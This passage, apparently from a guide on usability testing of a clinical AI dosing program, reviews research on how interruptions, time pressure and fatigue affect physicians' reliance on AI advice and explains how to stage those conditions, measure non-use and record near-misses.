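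Fear of liability is also missing from the test. According to the same review, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Fear of liability could make physicians check a dose more carefully. It could equally make them follow a dose they doubt, because an order that matches the program's advice seems easier to defend. Testers can ask physicians to sign each order and write down their reasons, as some hospitals would, but physicians can't be sued over an invented patient.

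## Testing under interruptions and time pressure

A physician who catches a wrong patient weight in a quiet room may miss it when a nurse interrupts with a question. The FDA asks device manufacturers to simulate distractions and multitasking where these matter, but lets them decide how. Experiments on how these conditions affect reliance on AI have produced conflicting results.

Cognitive load falls partly on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it. The load can come from the case itself, since a patient with six illnesses and twelve medicines gives a physician more to weigh than a patient with one illness. It can also come from an interruption, which makes the physician stop working on the dose and return to it later. A concurrent task, such as watching another patient's monitor, divides the physician's attention during the dosing decision. Time pressure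 gives the physician less time for the same work. A busy shift usually combines all four, and tiredness makes each harder to cope with, but testers should separate them because they may affect reliance differently.

### How load could change reliance

Many researchers expect load to increase over-reliance because checking a recommendation takes effort and following it takes almost none. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, treats it as established that high load makes people rely more on AI outputs. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people may put less effort into a task when an automated system is doing the same job, and a busy physician has more reason than most to save effort.

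Interruptions can also make clinicians forget checks they meant to do. For example, a physician might plan to compare the recorded weight with an earlier one, take a phone call, and return to a screen that has a dose ready to order and nothing to show that the comparison wasn't done.

But load could also make physicians ignore the program, because reading and weighing advice takes effort. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which people took less advice when it was harder to process. A hurried physician who knows a standard dose by heart might order it without looking at the recommendation, which would be under-reliance if the patient needed a different dose.

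Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) also note in *From 911 to Hospital* that stress may lead people to reject correct solutions or rely too heavily on mental shortcuts. They describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. If physicians respond similarly, they may be more likely to keep doing a weight check on a busy shift when training has made it routine than when it depends on somebody becoming suspicious.

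Time pressure may make people more likely to stick with the first answer they see or give. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, people saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. In the other, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Time pressure therefore seems to have increased reliance in the first experiment and reduced it in the second, although none of the participants were experts in the tasks.

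If this explanation is right, time pressure should make physicians follow more of the dosing program's overdose recommendations, because the program shows its recommendation immediately. Time pressure might have the opposite effect in a test where physicians give their own dose first, which is another reason to show the recommendation at the same point as the released program does.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision followed an AI's advice less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the extra time caused this, time pressure would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance. However, people may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice.

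### Interrupted prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for them. Prescribing it would have been a potentially lethal error for one patient, a serious error for five and a significant error for three.

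The system gave correct alerts for three patients, wrong alerts for three and no alerts for three. A correct alert warned of the dangerous medicine. When an alert was wrong, the system missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers had told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and had instructed them to always double-check alerts in the built-in drug reference.

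In each set of three patients, one case was simple, with three medicines and three other facts to consider. Another was complex, with eight medicines and nine other facts. The remaining case was simple, but an extra task appeared while the student was looking at the drug reference. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before going back.

| | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
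|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, correct alerts | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, wrong alerts | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Withheld the safe medicine, wrong alerts | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Wrong alerts greatly increased students' errors in every condition, but neither interruptions nor task complexity significantly changed how often the alerts misled them. Interrupted students withheld the safe medicine about ten percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

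The omission effect (the extra misses when people have the system) fell from 33 points in simple cases to about 25 in interrupted ones. It fell because interrupted students missed dangerous medicines more often when they had no alerts at all, not because they coped better with wrong alerts. A manufacturer who reported only the omission effect could wrongly conclude that interruptions made the system safer.

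Lyell and colleagues conclude that interruptions and complexity "had no impact" on automation bias, a stronger claim than their data support. They chose a sample of students large enough to detect differences of 25 points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point effect. Over-reliance was also so common in the simple cases that it had limited room to rise.

The interruption also didn't reach every student, because it appeared only when they opened drug information. Of the 120 students, 36 were never interrupted in the case without alerts, 22 in the case with correct alerts and four in the case with wrong alerts. The researchers left these students out of the comparison.

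Lyell and colleagues suggest that interruptions had little effect because students had plenty of time to remember what they had been doing and could see their half-finished orders on the screen. This is plausible, but the paper reports no resumption times to support it. The researchers also suspect that their complex cases were not much harder than the simple ones, because students without alerts missed almost the same share of dangerous medicines in both.

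### Felt load and missed errors

The same group later examined whether high load had caused the errors. According to the summary in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), students found the complex cases significantly more demanding, but those who missed dangerous medicines experienced less load than those who caught them.

The most likely explanation is that relying on the alerts reduced the load, because it spared students the hard work of looking up eight medicines and comparing them with a patient's history. Alternatively, some students may have found a case easy, become overconfident and overlooked the danger. The finding does not show that a heavier workload protects against errors, because it compares students who made errors with students who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in diligence or knowledge.

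Complexity may still have affected how students worked. They spent 19.5 percent of their time on the drug reference in complex cases and 33.6 percent in simple ones, though they were about equally likely in both to open the entries that would have exposed the errors.

Testers of the dosing program should compare conditions they set themselves instead of sorting physicians by how busy they felt. A physician who reports a light load under constant interruption may be very capable, or may have stopped checking the program's recommendations.

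### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure in their experiment on estimating the percentage of tumor cells. Fifteen of their 28 participants had more than 15 years' experience. Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images, both with and without the AI. The researchers divided the images into two comparable sets and varied which set and which time condition came first.

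| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right first judgments that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Normalized weight of advice (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make it more severe. Both results are possible because the frequency count ignored the size of an error. The researchers called a judgment right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumor cells that a type of DNA test requires. If the true share was 20 percent, estimates of 26 and 60 percent were both wrong and counted equally.

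The evidence on severity is weak. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points. If we treat the cases as independent, the difference of 8.4 points is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues use descriptive statistics here and acknowledge that they may also have had too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

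The increase in the weight of advice is better supported (p = 0.017), but it was not necessarily a mistake. The countdown raised participants' average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone, so they had good reason to rely more on the AI. With the AI, the countdown raised their average error by 0.5 points. The AI may have reduced the effect of time pressure, although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

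For the dosing program, the testers should record the size of each wrong dose as well as the number of wrong doses, because time pressure could make overdoses larger without making them more common.

### Why load does not always raise over-reliance

The common assumption rests partly on flight simulations from the 1990s, in which people missed the automation's failures mainly when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Unlike a concurrent task, an interruption ends and leaves the person free to concentrate again, provided they remember what to do next. It may even prompt them to look again at a decision, which could explain why interrupted students withheld fewer safe medicines, if that result was not due to chance.

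The students' results also show that over-reliance does not require a heavy cognitive load. In simple, uninterrupted cases with no deadline, 79 percent of the students missed the dangerous medicine when the alerts were wrong.

Load probably matters more when it makes the advice harder to check. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored an automated system. Participants who saw plain numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of reading performed worse than those who read gauges with marked danger zones. In the prescribing experiment, the complex cases involved more medicines, but each one was as easy to look up as in the simpler cases.

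If this is right, the effect of load will depend on where the contrary evidence is. A physician with five patients waiting might still notice 70 kilograms displayed beside 154, but not open the details to find that the kidney result is three weeks old. The maker should test both errors under load, since a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Studies also disagree partly because some measure reliance in general and others measure over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which they reduced it, and suggest that the effect depends on the task or setting. A maker can't assume that over-reliance and under-reliance are both worst in the busiest condition, so it has to measure both under load.

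### Staging interruptions

The rate and kind of interruptions in the test should be based on observations of the workplace. The FDA describes a method called contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people use a similar device in its real surroundings and ask them about their work. For the dosing program, observers could follow emergency physicians through day, night and weekend shifts. They would note who made each interruption, what it was about, how long it lasted, what the physician was doing at the time and whether the physician could put off responding.

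Suppose testers count eight interruptions an hour, mostly questions from nurses and phone calls of less than a minute. In the invented study with 30 physicians, each physician treats five patients under load for about six minutes each, so the observed rate gives four interruptions in that half hour. Testers could interrupt four of the five cases once each and leave one alone, so that physicians don't learn to expect an interruption every time. One of the four interruptions has to come during the case with the planted overdose, or testers will learn little about how interruptions affect the response to wrong advice.

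The timing within that case determines what the physician is likely to forget.

| Moment of the interruption | What the physician has in mind | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation appears | The patient's weight and history | Forgets the weight and has nothing to compare with the program's |
| After it appears, before the order | The intention to check it | Returns to a finished-looking dose and orders it |
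| While the "details" panel is open | A value just read | Believes the check is complete |

An event on the screen should trigger the interruption, because physicians work at different speeds and an interruption at a fixed time would come at different steps. Every participant must also reach that event. If the nurse walked in whenever a physician opened the "details" panel, she would interrupt only the physicians who check the recommendation. The prescribing experiment had a version of this problem. The appearance of the recommendation is a better trigger because every physician sees it.

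The testers should script the interruption. The same actor could ask every physician the same question, such as whether another patient may eat before a scan, and give set replies to likely answers. The actor must not look at the dosing screen or mention anyone's weight. A question about numbers would probably interfere more than one about food, so if nurses on the ward often ask about doses, some of the scripted questions should be about doses.

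In the prescribing experiment, students had to deal with the interruption before they could continue. Emergency physicians can often say "give me a minute," and a realistic test should let them. This gives testers somewhat less control, because physicians who postpone the question finish checking the dose first. Testers can record who did so and report their results separately, but should not exclude them, since postponing an interruption may be how good physicians avoid errors.

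### Staging second tasks and time pressure

A concurrent task should also come from the job, as the carbon dioxide readings did in the spacecraft experiment. An emergency physician could be responsible for a second patient, whose monitor is visible across the room, and for messages about laboratory results. Testers should tell physicians to treat this work as they would on a shift. If testers say the messages matter most, physicians may neglect the dose for a reason that would not exist in the hospital.

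Time pressure is harder to stage convincingly. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel it because of high caseloads, and a fixed countdown may produce different behavior. In a test of the dosing program, the patient's blood pressure could fall while a nurse waits by the bed for the order. A growing list of waiting patients would add pressure without an on-screen clock.

If testers do need a time limit, they can set it in pilot sessions. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 clinicians to decide which emergency treatments 12 simulated trauma patients needed. For each patient, the clinicians heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half, and they had the length of the report plus 30 seconds to decide. In the pilots, this limit had forced people to make some decisions quickly but left them enough time to answer most questions.

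The clinicians made more correct decisions with the AI's information and recommendations than without AI support, even though three of the 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong. But every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how time pressure affected their reliance on the AI.

The FDA advises against timing tasks that were not defined beforehand as time-critical. This advice concerns measurement, so a test can still include realistic urgency, but it is a reason not to impose an arbitrary deadline. Ordering the first antibiotic dose for a severe infection is a good candidate for a time-critical task. The maker could put the expert panel's limit on the delay in the test plan and count later orders as failures. It would have no such justification for timing physicians' reviews of a stable patient's dose.

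Researchers would test interruptions, second tasks and time pressure separately to find out which one matters. A maker has less reason to separate them in a summative test, because physicians will face all three together. Separate tests belong in the formative stage, when the maker can still change the screen. For example, if interruptions make physicians forget to check the weight, the program could mark it as unconfirmed until someone has looked at it.

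### Comparing each physician with and without load

Physicians vary greatly in skill and caution, so testers learn more from comparing each one with and without load than from comparing two groups. Each physician then needs two overdose cases. If everyone saw the same one under load, a difference between the cases could look like an effect of load. Half of the physicians should also start under load, so the testers need four groups to cover every combination:

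| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet, overdose case A | Load, overdose case B |
| 2 | Quiet, overdose case B | Load, overdose case A |
| 3 | Load, overdose case A | Quiet, overdose case B |
| 4 | Load, overdose case B | Quiet, overdose case A |

The number of participants should then be a multiple of four, so the maker would recruit 32 physicians instead of 30. Rosbach and colleagues dropped surplus participants to keep their design balanced.

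In the invented study, six of 30 physicians followed the overdose recommendation in the quiet room and 12 followed it under load. Lyell and colleagues analyzed paired results like these with McNemar's test, which counts only the participants who behaved differently in the two conditions. Suppose four physicians followed both overdose recommendations, 16 rejected both, eight followed only the one under load and two followed only the one in the quiet room. If load made no difference, each of the ten who changed would be equally likely to err in either condition, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time.

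Even a doubling of over-reliance could be chance in a test of this size, so a maker that finds no significant difference has not shown that load is harmless. But a summative test has to establish whether physicians can use the program safely in realistic conditions, and if 12 physicians order an overdose under load, that is a serious problem regardless of how many do so in a quiet room. A maker with time for only one condition should test under load.

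The quiet condition mainly helps identify why physicians miss the weight. Those who miss it in both conditions may have trouble seeing or understanding it. Those who miss it only under load may have known to check it but forgotten, which calls for a different remedy.

### Checking that the load was real

A staged interruption may not trouble someone who handles dozens every night, so the testers have to check that the load condition was more demanding. The most common questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* explains that people rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also choose the more important aspect in each of the 15 possible pairs, and the number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight. The simpler "raw" version averages the ratings without weights.

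One physician's ratings might look like this:

| | Quiet | Under load | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 80 | 5 |
| Performance (100 = complete failure) | 25 | 35 | 2 |
| Effort | 45 | 65 | 3 |
| Frustration | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| **Raw score** | **30** | **50** | |
| **Weighted score** | **37** | **66** | |

Both versions show a clear rise, and the raw version takes less time. The separate ratings are worth reporting because they show where the load came from. Here, time pressure accounts for 50 of the 120 points by which the six ratings rose. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advice, used only three questions, on mental demand, effort and frustration. Without a question on time pressure, that shorter form could not confirm that a staged deadline made participants feel rushed.

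The questionnaire has no universal threshold for a high load. *Workload, Usability, and Engagement with a Mobile App Supporting Video Observation* classed scores below 33 as low and scores above 66 as high, but it derived these limits using ratings for medication reminder apps. For the dosing program, the observers who count interruptions could also ask physicians to fill in the questionnaire after comparable work on real shifts. If physicians rate that work at 65 and the staged load at 50, the test is too easy.

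Participants can tell which condition the testers meant to be busy and may rate it accordingly. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* urges caution about its own NASA-TLX results for this reason. It also notes that AI may replace one kind of load with another, because emergency clinicians write less but have to check the AI's drafts for mistakes. A single workload score might then stay the same.

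Participants also give the ratings after the work, so the ratings can miss a short peak in load when the recommendation appears. Cau (2025) notes that studies of AI-assisted decisions rarely measure load during the task. Some researchers do so by recording the brain's electrical activity, as Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) did in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, but a summative test should resemble physicians' normal work, which doesn't involve wearing electrodes.

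Performance on the second task is a more practical measure. Testers could give physicians five minutes of laboratory messages alone, then compare the share they handle correctly with the share they handle correctly while prescribing. A fall from 95 to 70 percent would suggest that the two tasks together exceeded the physicians' capacity. An unchanged share is harder to interpret, because the load may have been light or the physician may have answered every message by giving the dose less attention. Another physician might ignore the messages and give the dose full attention. Testers therefore need to interpret the message results together with the orders.

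After an interruption, testers can measure how long the physician takes to resume work on the dose. A long delay suggests that the physician lost their train of thought, but it could also mean that they sensibly reread the record. A quick return may be worse if the physician skips the weight check and goes straight to the order button. Because resuming work is not itself time-critical, it makes sense to measure resumption times in the pilot sessions. In the summative test, observers can instead record which step the physician returns to.

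## Testing tired clinicians

Fatigue takes hours to build up and usually takes sleep to remove, so testers can't alternate tired and rested cases within an hour, as they can alternate quiet cases with ones that a nurse interrupts. Each physician has to come on two different days, and anything else that changes between the visits, such as practice with the program, can look like an effect of fatigue.

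The UN civil aviation agency, ICAO, defines fatigue in *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management* as a physiological state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by sleep loss, a long time awake, the phase of the body clock, or workload. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Fatigue management* applies the same definition to mechanics and air traffic controllers, and the definition suits physicians equally well.

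| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Sleep loss | A physician slept four hours last night instead of eight |
| Time awake | A physician slept well but has now been up for 20 hours |
| Time of day | A physician slept all afternoon but is working at 4 a.m. |
| Long work on one task | A rested physician has reviewed doses for three hours without a break |

A night shift can combine all four, and each can make the others worse. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues cite their earlier review of experiments, in which sleep loss harmed performance about three times as much at night as by day. Sleep loss also harmed performance less on complex tasks than on simple ones, such as reacting to a signal. A physician who is slow to notice an alarm at 4 a.m. may therefore still reason fairly well about a dose.

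### Three ways to test tired physicians

The maker can test physicians after a real shift, tire them with a long session, or keep them awake on purpose.

| | After a real shift | Long session | Planned sleep loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High, because the job itself causes the fatigue | Low, because hours of similar cases are unlike a shift | Moderate, because participants are sleepy but have not worked a shift |
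| Control | Low, because shifts differ in length and pace | High | High, because testers set the hours awake |
| Ethics | Physicians are tired anyway, but get home later | Few concerns | Testers cause the fatigue and must keep participants safe |
| Main confounds | The most exhausted physicians may not volunteer | Practice increases along with tiredness | Time of day, and volunteers who tolerate sleep loss well |

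Testing after a real shift works only if the shift is tiring enough. Oura's *New study examines the impact of on call schedules on physician sleep* describes a study that tracked 96 first-year physicians for eight weeks with the company's sleep-tracking rings. On-call shifts of 24 hours made them sleepier and less attentive, but night shifts of 12 hours or less did not have similar effects. If some of the dosing program's users work 24-hour shifts, a test after short night shifts could miss the fatigue that matters most. The maker should also recruit physicians before it knows how hard their shifts will be, and report how many went home instead of taking the test.

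A long session is the easiest fatigue test to arrange, but its results are the hardest to interpret. A physician who checks the patient's weight less carefully in the fourth hour may be tired, or may have become complacent after 40 correct recommendations. Testers could separate these causes by giving a second group the same cases over several days. A long session may also fail to make anyone sleepy, as happened in a military experiment with sessions of one to two hours.

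That experiment, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), kept military personnel awake for about 24 hours. Participants searched sonar images of the seabed for threats at 7 a.m., at 6 p.m., soon after midnight and again at 7 a.m. They couldn't have caffeine, nicotine, alcohol or naps. Researchers tested their breath for alcohol in the evening, watched them through the night and made sure an alert person drove them home. The researchers still had to exclude five of the 41 participants because they couldn't confirm that those five had stayed awake.

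Such strict control also makes the test less realistic. Physicians on a night shift drink coffee and treat patients, while these participants watched television or played video games between sessions. A physician who has stayed awake for a test can't safely go on duty afterwards, so the maker would have to arrange time off as well as transport. Recruiting physicians who have just worked a tiring shift is usually better for a summative test. Planned sleep loss suits research into how fatigue works, where control matters more.

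### Testing each physician rested and tired

In a crossover, each physician takes the test in both conditions. For the dosing program, the two visits might look like this:

| | Rested visit | Tired visit |
|---|---|---|
| Night before | Normal sleep at home | Night shift |
| 7:30 a.m. | Reaction test and sleepiness rating | The same |
| 8:00 a.m. | Ten patients, with one overdose recommendation near the end | Ten similar patients, with a different overdose recommendation |
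| 9:00 a.m. | Neutral interview about the cases | The same, then a full explanation of both visits |
| Afterwards | Normal day | Ride home and sleep |

Half of the 32 physicians start with the tired visit, and the testers also vary which set of patients comes first. At least a week should pass between the visits, so that physicians recover and forget some of the details.

The experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which the tired sessions always came last, shows why the order of sessions matters. Participants took an average of 103 minutes to search the images with automated help when alert and 73 minutes when tired the next morning, and their false alarm rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. Practice is a more likely explanation than a benefit from losing sleep, but the design can't separate the two, and practice may also have hidden some harm from fatigue.

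The first overdose can put physicians on guard, so the testers should also compare first visits alone, although this leaves only 16 physicians in each condition. For the same reason, they have to postpone the full explanation of the planted errors. To keep anyone from learning a wrong dose in the meantime, they can tell all participants at the first visit not to use the invented cases to guide treatment.

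Holding both visits at 8 a.m. keeps the time of day constant, but it may understate the danger at 4 a.m., when the body clock adds to the effect of sleep loss. If a colleague can cover for the physician, the tired visit could take place during the last hours of the night. The comparison could not then separate the effects of sleep loss and time of day, but the two also occur together in the work the test is meant to represent.

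### Checking that participants are tired

The most common objective check for tiredness is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as quickly as possible whenever a light or other signal appears. Tiredness can slow responses only slightly. In one experiment, 32 engineering students did the task once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Their average reaction time rose from 293 to 309 milliseconds, and the average for their slowest tenth of responses rose from 417 to 446. Because people differ from one another by more than this, testers should compare each physician's result with that physician's own rested result.

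A sleepiness scale takes only a few seconds to complete. The Karolinska scale runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). The military personnel averaged about 4 in the first two sessions, 6.4 soon after midnight and 8.1 the next morning. All but three of their ratings after a session matched the rating before it. Either the sessions did not make them sleepier, or they repeated their earlier rating.

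Sleep records show why someone is tired. Smith and colleagues tracked sleep with a wristband that records movement. A mathematical model then used sleep, hours awake and time of day to estimate alertness on a scale from 0 to 100, where scores below 70 mean a high risk of errors. The average score fell from 87 before the evening session to 58 before the last one. The score predicts how alert someone with that sleep history should be, so it can't show whether a particular person is coping unusually well or badly.

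Hospital shift records give the start and end of each shift but may miss naps, breaks and second jobs. Testers should ask about these, and about when the physician last woke up and last had coffee. Naps may matter a great deal, though an editorial on a small trial, quoted in Respiratory Therapy, treats the benefit of a 30-minute nap for sleep-deprived anesthesiologists as a hypothesis for future trials. A workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX can't replace these checks, because a rested physician can also find a case demanding.

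If a physician is no sleepier after the night shift, the testers should report this but keep the result. Dropping everyone who copes well with nights would make the program look more dangerous than it is, because its actual users will include such people.

### Do tired people check automation less?

Many researchers assume that tired clinicians are more likely to trust AI uncritically. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of their shift. In its trial registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences also lists fatigue during long shifts among the factors that may make physicians trust AI uncritically, but the trial did not compare tired and rested physicians.

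The experiment with 32 engineering students found the opposite. The students operated the simulated spacecraft life support system described earlier. Its automated aid was right until near the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students encountered this error during the day, and the other half encountered it at night, after more than 20 hours awake.

| | Day | Night, after sleep loss |
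|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Needed readings checked before a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time spent before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The students probably knew they were impaired and made up for it by checking more carefully. This took more effort, and at night they responded more slowly to a second task. A physician with five patients waiting may have no effort to spare, so this result may not hold in a busy emergency department. The result also rests on one wrong diagnosis per student and 16 students in each condition.

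Clegg and colleagues looked for the same compensation without planned sleep loss. They tested 49 people on the spacecraft simulation, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. The early group inspected the system more often before the aid's first error, and took more steps to check the wrong diagnosis than an earlier correct one. The afternoon group checked both equally. But the early group's diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, and only 17 percent of all repairs after the wrong diagnosis were correct.

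In another simulation that involved several tasks at once, people noticed a red warning light 64 percent of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85 percent in the afternoon. This drop occurred only when the main task was difficult. Tired physicians might check the recommended dose carefully but overlook a warning elsewhere on the screen, so the test should include some cases where the dose itself looks wrong and others where only a warning elsewhere shows the problem.

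In the sonar experiment, an automated system circled possible threats, and participants had to confirm or reject each circle. They confirmed 27 percent of the false circles when alert, 21 percent after midnight and 23 percent the next morning. They rejected 22, 17 and 19 percent of the correct ones. The data favored no change in under-reliance (rejecting correct circles) but were inconclusive about over-reliance (confirming false ones). Tired participants became worse at judging which of their answers were right, and they were more confident in their false alarms the next morning than when alert. Testers should therefore not take a tired physician's confidence during the interview as a sign that the physician checked the dose.

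Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* gives more reason for concern. It describes a laboratory experiment at Washington State University which suggests that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected, such as a wrong dose recommended by a program that has been right for weeks.

There is little direct evidence on how tired clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. None of the three automation experiments involved clinicians or a modern AI system, and none measured medical diagnosis. The maker therefore can't assume that fatigue increases over-reliance, or that tired physicians will compensate. Participants in all three experiments also received the advice whether or not they wanted it, while physicians at work can often save effort by not asking for it.

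### When doctors stopped opening an AI tool

A trial in a busy emergency department suggests that many physicians do this. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes the four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. The trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs from the system clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet physicians' use fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study period, and each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the system by 28 percent (95 percent interval 17 to 38). At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 21 percent after four hours and 7 percent after eight.

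Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the system, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry record that appears to belong to this trial, because the principal investigator it lists led SHAKED's development, according to American Friends of Rambam's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026). The record lists the study as observational, so the two units may have differed in other ways.

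Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue but reports no measure of it. Physicians late in a shift may also have had a more crowded department, fewer new patients or cases they already understood. The fall over the four weeks may have had another cause, such as fading novelty. Physicians also used the system selectively, with about three times the odds of use for radiology consultations. The trial is good evidence that use can fall sharply even when advice is sound, but it does not show that tiredness was the reason. There were so few inappropriate outputs that the trial also provides little evidence on whether physicians followed wrong advice more often late in a shift.

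### Counting non-use

If every physician in a summative test is told to use the dosing program, the test can't show whether tired physicians would have ignored it. Physicians should be asked to treat each patient as they would on a shift. If the ordering screen will work without the program in the hospital, it must also do so in the test, and the moderator must not remind anyone to open the program.

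The testers then have to count non-use separately, because the over-reliance rate includes only recommendations that physicians saw. Suppose the 32 physicians in the crossover had these results in the cases with a wrong weight:

| | Rested | After a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the program | 28 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Opened it and ordered the overdose | 7 of 28 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Did not open it and ordered the overdose | 1 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
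| All overdoses | 8 of 32 (25%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |

Over-reliance was 25 percent in both conditions, but tired physicians used the program much less and ordered slightly more overdoses, mostly because they calculated the dose themselves from the wrong weight. The equal rates don't prove that fatigue had no effect on over-reliance, because the 16 physicians who still opened the program when tired may have been the most careful or the least sure of the dose.

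Non-use also differs from under-reliance, since a physician can't reject a recommendation without seeing it. Skipping the program does no harm if the physician calculates a safe dose by hand, but it is dangerous if the physician forgets to adjust for weak kidneys, because the program could have caught the mistake. The testers should therefore assess every final order, whether or not the physician opened the program.

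Observers need to record more than who opened the program, because people can see advice without acting on it. ReachMD describes the MARS-ED trial, in which internal medicine specialists in an emergency department saw an AI's risk score after making their first assessment and plan. The score predicted patients' outcomes well, but physicians changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. For the dosing program, observers should distinguish between physicians who never opened it, those who closed it before the dose appeared, and those who saw the dose but ordered a different one.

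When many physicians don't use the program, the testers observe few decisions on wrong advice. In the example, only 16 tired physicians saw the overdose recommendation. The testers could add a final case in which the program is already open and recommends another overdose. For physicians who skipped the program earlier, this would be the first wrong recommendation they see during the visit. The testers should report this case separately, because it shows what tired physicians do with wrong advice once they see it, but not how often they would choose to look.

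## Recording near-misses

Two physicians can arrive at the same safe dose in different ways. One compares the patient's recorded weights and rejects the overdose that the dosing program recommends. The other orders the overdose, notices the earlier weight a minute later and replaces the order with the safe dose. Testers who look only at final orders count both as successes and miss that one patient came close to harm.

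According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, close calls are more frequent than harmful events and easier for staff to discuss, and they can also show how people recover from mistakes. If three physicians cancel an overdose because of the same line on the screen, the maker knows to make that line more prominent.

### What counts as a close call

The FDA defines a close call as a case in which a user has difficulty with the device, or makes an error that could have caused harm, but recovers before any harm occurs. The definition dates from 2016, and Research Collective does not list it among those that changed in August 2026.

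If the participant does not recover, the event is a use error rather than a near-miss. A physician who signs an order for an overdose and moves on to the next patient has made a use error, even though the patient is simulated.

A difficulty is a close call only if it endangers someone. A physician might open three menus before finding how to print the dosing summary, which endangers nobody. The FDA still wants testers to note repeated attempts and apparent confusion and to ask about them in the interview, because they may point to an error that another user would make.

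Ordinary deliberation is harder to distinguish from a near-miss. A physician who reads the recommended overdose, hesitates, compares the weights and orders the right dose has used the program as its maker hoped. If testers recorded this as a near-miss, a program that helped physicians catch errors would look dangerous. Testers can't see when a physician stops believing a recommendation, so they need to define a near-miss by an action. A sensible choice is the first step toward ordering the wrong dose, such as pressing a button marked "Use this dose." If the program fills in the order form automatically, correcting the form counts as deliberation, because the physician has not yet taken that step.

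In patient safety more broadly, near-misses also include cases where luck or somebody else prevented the harm. The FDA's term is narrower because the user has to be the one who recovers. If a pharmacist stops an overdose that a physician ordered, the physician has still made a use error, since the order could have caused harm.

### Following right advice without checking it

Suppose the program recommends the right dose for an 80-kilogram patient, and the physician orders it without looking at the weight. This is neither a use error nor a close call, because the order was correct and the physician had no mistake to recover from. But if the recorded weight had been wrong, the same behavior would have led to a wrong dose.

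Testers should separately record unchecked following, which means following advice, right or wrong, without looking at the evidence that would confirm or refute it. One reason is that they can observe it far more often than over-reliance. In the invented study, physicians under load saw 120 right recommendations and 30 wrong ones. If each decision were independent, a rate based on 120 decisions would have about half the margin of error of one based on 30.

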